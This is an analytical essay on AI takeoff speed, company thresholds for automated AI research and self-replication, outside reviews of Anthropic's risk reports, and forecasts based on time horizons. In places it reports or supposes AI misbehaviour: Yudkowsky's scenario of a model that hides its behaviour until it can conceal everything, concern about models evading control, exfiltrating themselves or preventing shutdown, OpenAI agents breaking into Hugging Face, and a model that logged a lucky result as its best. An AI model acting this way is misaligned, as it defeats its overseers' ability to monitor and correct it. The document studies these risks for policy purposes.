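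The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain adds to that effort, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Recalcitrance might also drop suddenly, for example if one missing idea had been holding back a system that already had plenty of chips. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely, and he took seriously the possibility of one lasting days or even minutes.

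The example of the missing idea applies less well today than it did in 2014, because developers already use about as many chips as they can afford. If someone found such an idea now, there would be less idle hardware to run it on. But the argument about self-improvement still applies.

### Worse versions come first

The economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in a book by the two of them. Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario to Hanson, though Hanson has not confirmed that the description is fair. In this scenario, each AI system contributes at most a tiny part of the world's progress, so AI improves mainly through the work of the whole economy. Growth accelerates continuously as AI takes on a larger share of that work. Growth would still become fast, because Hanson predicted that the world economy would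 eventually take between a month and a year to double. A monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year.

Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be computer copies of human brains, which now looks less likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is now the main defender of gradual change, and his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments and added others.

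Christiano's central argument is that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. Competition supports both premises, since many developers want the profits and a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. When the best system arrives, it would have to compete with others nearly as good. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

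In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that advanced AI systems will have precursors but denies that the precursors must have nearly as much effect as those systems. For example, an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the critical one but produced little power. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing techniques but was far better at Go than earlier programs.

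Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers make each AI system as useful as they can. He argues that abilities tend to improve steadily when people work on them, though they can change abruptly when nobody is aiming for them. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a large gain in general ability, whether or not anyone was aiming for it.

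Revenue growth is some evidence for Christiano's view. If models short of human level were like chimpanzees, few people would pay for them. Yet Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The intermediate stages are clearly useful. A later design could still be far more useful, but it would enter a world already full of capable competitors.

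### A test in world output

To make the disagreement concrete, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest global economic growth in history.

AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same rule to estimates of past world output, checking whether every doubling had followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which the estimates are very rough. The historical record therefore mostly supports the gradual view, but it includes nothing comparable to a machine that does research.

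The test is a poor guide to whether AI itself improves smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and points out that AI may have little effect on the total until it is close to overtaking the rest. For example, suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and the rest grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of the AI part | First one-year doubling of world output begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Result of the test |
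|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | after 6.4 years | 119% | slow |
| 10-fold | after 2.1 years | 26% | fast |

Neither case contains a jump, but the test classifies them differently because one curve is steeper. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so both rows resemble the growth of real companies, though no company could sustain tenfold growth for long.

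Yudkowsky objects to using economic output at all. In the scenario he considers most likely, regulation and habit hold back every weaker system, so growth stays at about 5% a year until a superintelligent system kills everyone. If he is right, anyone waiting for unusual growth would wait too long. The test measures how much the economy changes before the most powerful systems arrive. That matters for warning, but it leaves out any ability that companies have not yet put to use.

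### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

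The argument for gradual change depends on the delay between a new ability and its effects. In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, such as a language model, from innovation, such as a code editor built on it, and from diffusion, in which people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. A sudden advance in models would still have to pass through the slower stages. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, he says he expects the same of recursive self-improvement. As evidence of slow adoption, he cites figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

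Those figures date from 2025, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, once a standard example of a job that AI was expected to replace soon. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision, even translation or customer support.

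Narayanan and Kapoor have since published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which answers common misunderstandings and compares their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement. The scenario's forecasters reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. They expect the resulting models to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will be irrelevant.

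The slow spread of AI through the economy is good evidence about how quickly most workplaces change, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, which requires only AI companies to adopt AI. They have done so very quickly. By August 2026, AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on what happens after self-improvement, because a much better model would still need laboratories, factories, customers and legal permission before it could change most of the world.

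Slow adoption cannot settle the dispute between Yudkowsky on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other, since both sides expect the economy to absorb early AI slowly. They disagree about whether a later system could get around the barriers to adoption. If anything, slow adoption counts against Christiano's expectation that the world would be in turmoil before the most powerful systems arrived, though it is too early to call that prediction wrong.

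### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Recent models can be used to test directly whether capability rises smoothly. The clearest candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic found that scores on its capability index had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where it placed the start of the faster trend. The highest figure depends on the difference between two models released two months apart. The gap between Mythos Preview and an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year is more informative. The model scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

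The lead was a little larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Some individual abilities changed much more abruptly. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview could do this reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it remained well ahead of older models when Anthropic removed those flaws. The change was smaller in a test of reproducing known security flaws in real software, where the success rate rose from 67% with Opus 4.6 to 83% with Mythos Preview.

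A steady rise in skill can produce a sudden jump in success when a task has many steps. If an attack requires 20 steps in a row, a model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, while one that completes each 95% of the time succeeds in about 36%. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a precursor can have most of the necessary ability and almost none of the effect. It also supports Christiano to some extent, because anyone measuring the separate steps would have seen the change coming.

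Todd considers four explanations for the Mythos jump: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this explanation. It appeared nine days after Mythos Preview and scored almost exactly on the old trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concludes that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was also on the trend, but that Opus 5 rose above it in July 2026 and scored about the same as Mythos 5, the strongest model of the previous month. The Opus line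 therefore rose above the old trend about three months after Mythos Preview did. Later internal models kept improving at the faster pace, according to METR's assessment, so progress as a whole did not return to its old rate.

None of this tests the critical-point argument directly. Anthropic looked at the advances that it could identify in Mythos Preview, interviewed the people behind them, and concluded that AI had not helped significantly. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check this. If Anthropic is right, the jump shows that ordinary research can put one model several months ahead of trend, but we can learn little from it about what happens when AI does the research.

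### What outsiders see

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of technology and cybersecurity companies because of safety concerns. Axios reported that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it published a chart showing that the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5 from the public and released the more restricted Fable 5 instead.

Holding models back can make steady progress look sudden. On the old trend of 13.6 points a year, a company that released nothing for nine months would next release a model about ten points better. The public would see a bigger jump than the roughly eight points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even though progress inside the company had been steady. Many small releases could also make a real jump look gradual.

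The public got some warning of Mythos Preview because Anthropic published its test results before most people could use the model. But such warning depends on what a company decides to publish, and it could also depend on how the AI system behaves. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would not act at all, because it would expect to be caught. Its good behaviour might reassure its developers until a slightly better system could hide everything.

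A gradual rise in capability gives people more chances to react, but this helps only if they take them. Christiano expected that powerful AI would arrive in a world already alarmed by weaker systems. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Covid, when governments had plenty of warning of each wave but did not hurry to build more vaccine factories.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Both sides of the dispute assume that AI has a level of intelligence that can rise smoothly or suddenly. Chollet rejected this assumption in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is an ability to solve particular kinds of problems in a particular environment, and that much of human intelligence lies in language, tools and institutions, so improving a brain alone would achieve little. He added that scientists already improve their own tools and use ever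 more resources, yet science progresses at a roughly steady rate.

The records of recent models partly support Chollet. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's human reference level on nearly all of its automated research tasks, but only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In one session, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had almost identical scores on the capability index, but behaved very differently when Anthropic asked them to plan a project to design 30 proteins in 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work.

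Still, Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion requires AI systems to get better at the particular skills that improve AI, and does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. In reply to the example of science, Yudkowsky argues that scientists could improve their instruments and methods but not their own brains, so their record may not apply to systems that can improve themselves. Chollet's objection is more serious for the last step of the argument, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that is superintelligent in nearly everything.

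### Whether anyone can measure a jump

To say that one advance was bigger than another, we need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. If one student gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

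The Epoch Capabilities Index appears to avoid this problem. It relates a model's score on a benchmark to the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here α (alpha) is how sharply the benchmark distinguishes between models. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The formula therefore treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. This follows from the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the data just as well.

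METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while the index has risen in something close to a straight line over the same progress. Lewis points out that if the time horizon were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. The tests also change, because people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. Lewis suggests that this might explain why both measures appeared to accelerate in 2024.

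This is a strong objection to statements such as "AI is progressing twice as fast". It is a weaker objection to the claim that a particular jump occurred, because stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create or remove a sharp break at a single date. A change in the benchmarks at that date could still create a false break.

Some questions about continuity can also be answered without a scale of intelligence. Researchers can measure how many months pass before a second developer matches the leader, or how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, which is the measure *r* uses. Both measures have consistent units. The most useful figure for judging how much warning people would have may be the time between two recognisable events, such as AI taking over most research at one company and AI outperforming the best people in other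 fields.

### Whether a company can explode

Salvaggio's objection that the "self" in self-improvement is a company also affects how sudden the change could be. AI agents built on the same model share its training, so their ideas tend to converge. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces noise instead of a better signal.

As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents could not see the papers, and the researchers who wrote them graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but did badly at deciding what evidence would answer a question and at recognising when to abandon an approach and start again. The experiment shows a weakness in the models of mid-2026, but it doesn't show that later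 models would have it.

Yudkowsky asks whether one AI system or a whole population of them could pass the critical point, and his argument also covers well-coordinated groups. A company made up of people, models and chips could pass it too, if each round of improvement led to a larger one.

Including the company makes a very sudden change less likely. While people still choose the projects, review the results and buy the chips, every round of improvement has to wait for them. These waits act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, which kept the reaction slow enough to control even after it had passed the critical point. As companies hand more of these steps to AI, the waits shrink, and the same gain from each round would produce much faster growth.

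## Capability thresholds: how they are set and whether they work

AI companies can't calculate the point at which self-replication or self-improvement would sustain itself, so several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or halt. A threshold needs a clear description of the level, a way to tell whether a model has reached it, and a response that the developer can carry out in time.

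Most thresholds concern what outsiders might do with a released model, such as making a biological weapon. A developer can reduce that risk by restricting who uses the model and for what. Self-improvement happens inside the company, often before any release, and the people who would have to slow it down benefit from the faster research.

### What the three companies promise

The main policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (revised July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised April 2026). They define self-improvement as follows.

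| Company and level | What a model must do to reach it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Be able to replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Outside review of risk reports, plus security and monitoring projects |
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
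| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or deliver a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Safeguards during development, not only before release |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Tighter security and an internal safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Be able to do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost | The same review, with exceptional security if the whole field adopts it |

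The same rate of progress can meet some of these definitions and not others. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is roughly at Anthropic's threshold and arguably past Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which has no numerical threshold. It is far short of OpenAI's Critical level, at which a step like the one between its early reasoning models o1 and o3 would take about four weeks instead of 20. OpenAI's High level is much lower. The automated research intern that OpenAI says it has built comes close to the mid-career engineer described there, although such an engineer should need less help than an intern.

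The companies' responses also differ. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would let development continue, but requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before staff put the model to high-risk uses such as automating AI research. This requirement is hard to apply to the acceleration level, because a model reaches that level only by having already sped up research. Google DeepMind tries to address this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly earlier, so that it has time to prepare.

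### How self-replication lost its threshold

None of the three companies now has a threshold for self-replication alone. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, it changed the trigger to a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said that replication at the levels it had first considered did not require the stronger safeguards.

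Google DeepMind's first framework, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises, included a domain for autonomy, meaning models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented machines. The current version has no such domain, but it has a lower-level threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. It also gives the risk of models exfiltrating themselves as one reason for tight security.

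OpenAI treats replication as a "research category". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these categories as emerging risks that OpenAI does not yet understand or test well enough to track formally. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), they also include a model hiding its abilities or preventing its shutdown.

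These changes are defensible, because an agent that can copy itself does limited harm if it has no money, machines or harmful aims. But success rates in replication tests have since risen steeply, and without a threshold, no company has promised a specific response to that rise.

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, proposed a much stricter limit. One of the red lines in their Beijing statement was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

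A red line forbids an activity, whereas the company thresholds mostly attach conditions to it. The Fudan systems arguably crossed the copying part of the line soon afterwards by installing working copies of themselves without human help, although people had ordered them to do so and had prepared the machine. The part about improvement permits most of what AI companies now do, because their staff approve the research and take part in it. It would start to restrict companies if they let AI systems build a successor alone. The statement had no means of enforcing either part.

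### What Anthropic means by a doubling

Anthropic's threshold is the most precise of the companies' definitions and the only one whose application outsiders have examined closely. Apart from the replacement of all research staff, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if two conditions hold.

1. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best earlier period of at least three model generations.
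2. AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still faster progress.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year to reach 81. That is three years of normal software progress (3 × 3 × 3), so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast.

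Anthropic has changed the definition repeatedly. In 2025, it had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model did not meet this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in an April revision that it meant doubling the models' rate of progress.

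A further revision, on 8 July, addressed whether AI would meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, ideas might become so hard to find that the rate of progress would halve without AI, but AI might double it, restoring the old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

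This is a sensible refinement, and Anthropic published the change along with the reasons for it. But it took effect only a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the models in the company's next risk report. Being able to change a threshold so soon before an assessment gives the company considerable control over the result.

### From the February report to METR's November review

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports that assess its models against these thresholds. The February report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. The report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR agreed because of later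 evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

The August report again rated the risk as low, but with less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that this was a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The private version put the factor just under two and, Brinsa reports, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

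In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" for a private indicator that stood at 1.97. That criticism seems right because, although both descriptions are accurate, a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic itself did.

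By then, Anthropic's public position had changed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the same month that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors, and urged companies to slow down. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, replied to METR that he shared many of its conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

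### Whether Anthropic had crossed its line

Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The published figures nearly support this conclusion but fall slightly short of the threshold as the policy words it.

METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the old pace, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. The other 20% alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The policy requires a doubling by this comparison too. It also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, but METR's baseline may have been a relatively slow period for Anthropic.

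However, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting a doubling. METR's range also extends well above two, and much of its evidence is redacted. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle the question, and Cotra's reading is at least as reasonable as Anthropic's.

### What crossing it would change

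Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop anything. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. In addition, it plans to do ambitious research on protecting its model weights from the best-resourced attackers.

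The policy sets out much more demanding standards for the whole industry. A developer at this level should be able to show that neither a hostile state nor its own chief executive could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, but it does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies in a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

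This is a retreat from the 2023 policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic says it changed the policy because, if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. That is true, though it suggests the old promise was weaker than it sounded.

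### An arbitrary line on a smooth curve

Setting the threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of progress is arbitrary, and a factor of 1.8 or 2.3 would have been just as defensible. Whether acceleration can be sustained depends on the returns to research effort, which a single measurement of speed is not enough to determine. Many useful rules are similarly arbitrary. A speed limit of 50 is hardly safer than one of 51, but drivers and police need to agree on a number.

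The bigger problem is that nobody can measure the speed well enough to enforce the threshold. METR considered values from about 1.3 to 3 possible, a range that dwarfs the difference between 1.97 and 2. When measurement is this poor, whether the threshold counts as met depends mainly on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to make the case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. It could hardly have done so last August, with a central estimate just below 2. The current policy treats the threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, and on the same evidence Anthropic could determine that it wasn't.

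OpenAI has shown how the stricter rule works in cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a model more advanced than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. But OpenAI was late to make this clear. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, experts interviewed for Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) disagreed about what the Critical level required. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked if such an attack did not meet it. One expert suggested that meeting it might require an even more serious type of security flaw.

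### Tests that run out

A test can warn of a threshold only while models still fail part of it. By August 2026, models scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research that the tests could no longer separate a good model from a better one. METR has a similar problem with its coding and optimisation tasks, on which models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

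Measuring the pace of progress avoids this problem because speed has no maximum score. Google DeepMind likewise allows itself to use information about its own research progress alongside tests. But a change of pace takes time to show. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend for what Anthropic considers ordinary reasons, and if the pace doubled, models would need about five months to build up the same lead. During that time, an assessor could easily mistake the start of a lasting acceleration for one unusually good model, while the company made as much progress as it previously made in ten months.

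Tests can stop being informative too early, while measurements of the pace of progress can become informative too late. A developer could use harder tests to decide when to prepare and the pace of progress to decide whether the strictest measures apply. Anthropic's policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it has not yet set any for automated research.

### Companies judging themselves

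A company has an incentive to find that its models haven't crossed its capability thresholds, because crossing one means accepting extra cost and scrutiny. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to represent the company's public mission, have to approve it only if the argument relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway.

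The rule on outside review is partly circular, because review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. The trust can ask for a review earlier, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed that report's section on automated research anyway, as part of its wider assessment at Anthropic.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. If so, OpenAI could end its promised halt whenever it decided its safeguards were adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google DeepMind's framework for relying on internal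 judgement with little outside accountability.

METR's reviews show that outsiders can improve the process. Its reviewers caught a counting error in the February survey and told the public how close the private estimate was to two. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, so the reviewers could correct the company's conclusions without being able to show the public why.

### Whether the response would come in time

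METR's verdict on the July models appeared 113 days after the cut-off date. At twice the earlier pace, 113 days brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. Anthropic also had newer internal models by then. METR agreed that the risk was low, so the delay did little harm. If progress kept accelerating, verdicts from the same process would arrive several model generations late.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It must also report within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, which shortens the wait if the company recognises the danger quickly. But security that could keep out the most capable states requires new facilities and working practices, which take much longer to put in place than a report takes to write, so a company that starts only when it reaches the threshold will be too late.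 Anthropic began its ambitious security projects in spring 2026, before it considered the threshold met. Starting early is probably more valuable than knowing exactly when the threshold is met.

### Why a rough line can still help

Because Anthropic had committed to a number, the factor of two, METR could compare the public wording with the private estimate, Cotra could dispute the verdict, and investors received a warning. Without that number, Anthropic could have described its research as "significantly faster" and nobody could have shown that it had crossed a threshold. Setting a threshold also means that the company makes some decisions before it knows which answer would suit it.

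These benefits depend on the threshold staying fixed long enough for someone else to check it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of those issued after the February rewrite changed the wording of this threshold. A rough threshold is still better than none, particularly if the developer publishes its estimate with a range and treats the threshold as crossed whenever it falls within that range. Treating a model just below the threshold as safe would be a mistake, though, because the error in measuring its effect is so large.

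### Thresholds in law

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules and includes risk tiers for loss of control. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate from its voluntary policy, so a company that crosses its own threshold has not necessarily broken any law.

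The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The precursor traits would work like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, since they are meant to stop development before the dangerous system exists. But building a system with those traits would be illegal, and the company would not judge its own compliance.

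It is difficult to choose traits that appear early enough to give warning but don't cover systems already in wide use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover such systems. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on how "recursive self-improvement" was defined. If the term covered any AI that helps to build better AI, as in Ord's usage, the ban would outlaw the normal work of every frontier developer. If it covered only a system that designs and builds its successor without human involvement, a company could stay within the law by keeping a few people in the process, however fast the models were improving.

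## Forecasts of when it could happen

The time governments and companies have to settle such definitions depends on when AI could take over AI research. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some model the research process, and others rely on judgement. They also predict different events, from AI that replaces a company's programmers to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, so forecasts with different dates may be consistent.

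### Extending the trend in time horizons

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement procedure.

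1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, an average of their successful times becomes the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

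A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people would. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could split them up.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026, the best models' horizons were too long for the task suite, which gives unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks. In November 2026, they reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

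If that pace continues, the time until the horizon reaches *H* hours is

3.6 × log₂(*H* / 27) months

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or 9.5 months, which puts it at about September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, at about October 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, those dates would move to about June 2028 and mid-2030.

### Why the trend may mislead

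Errors in the horizon itself have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace would shift the forecast dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time as well.

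Increasing task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range before 2025, so the long-run trend overstates their earlier progress.

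The 50% bar is also low for work that nobody checks. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

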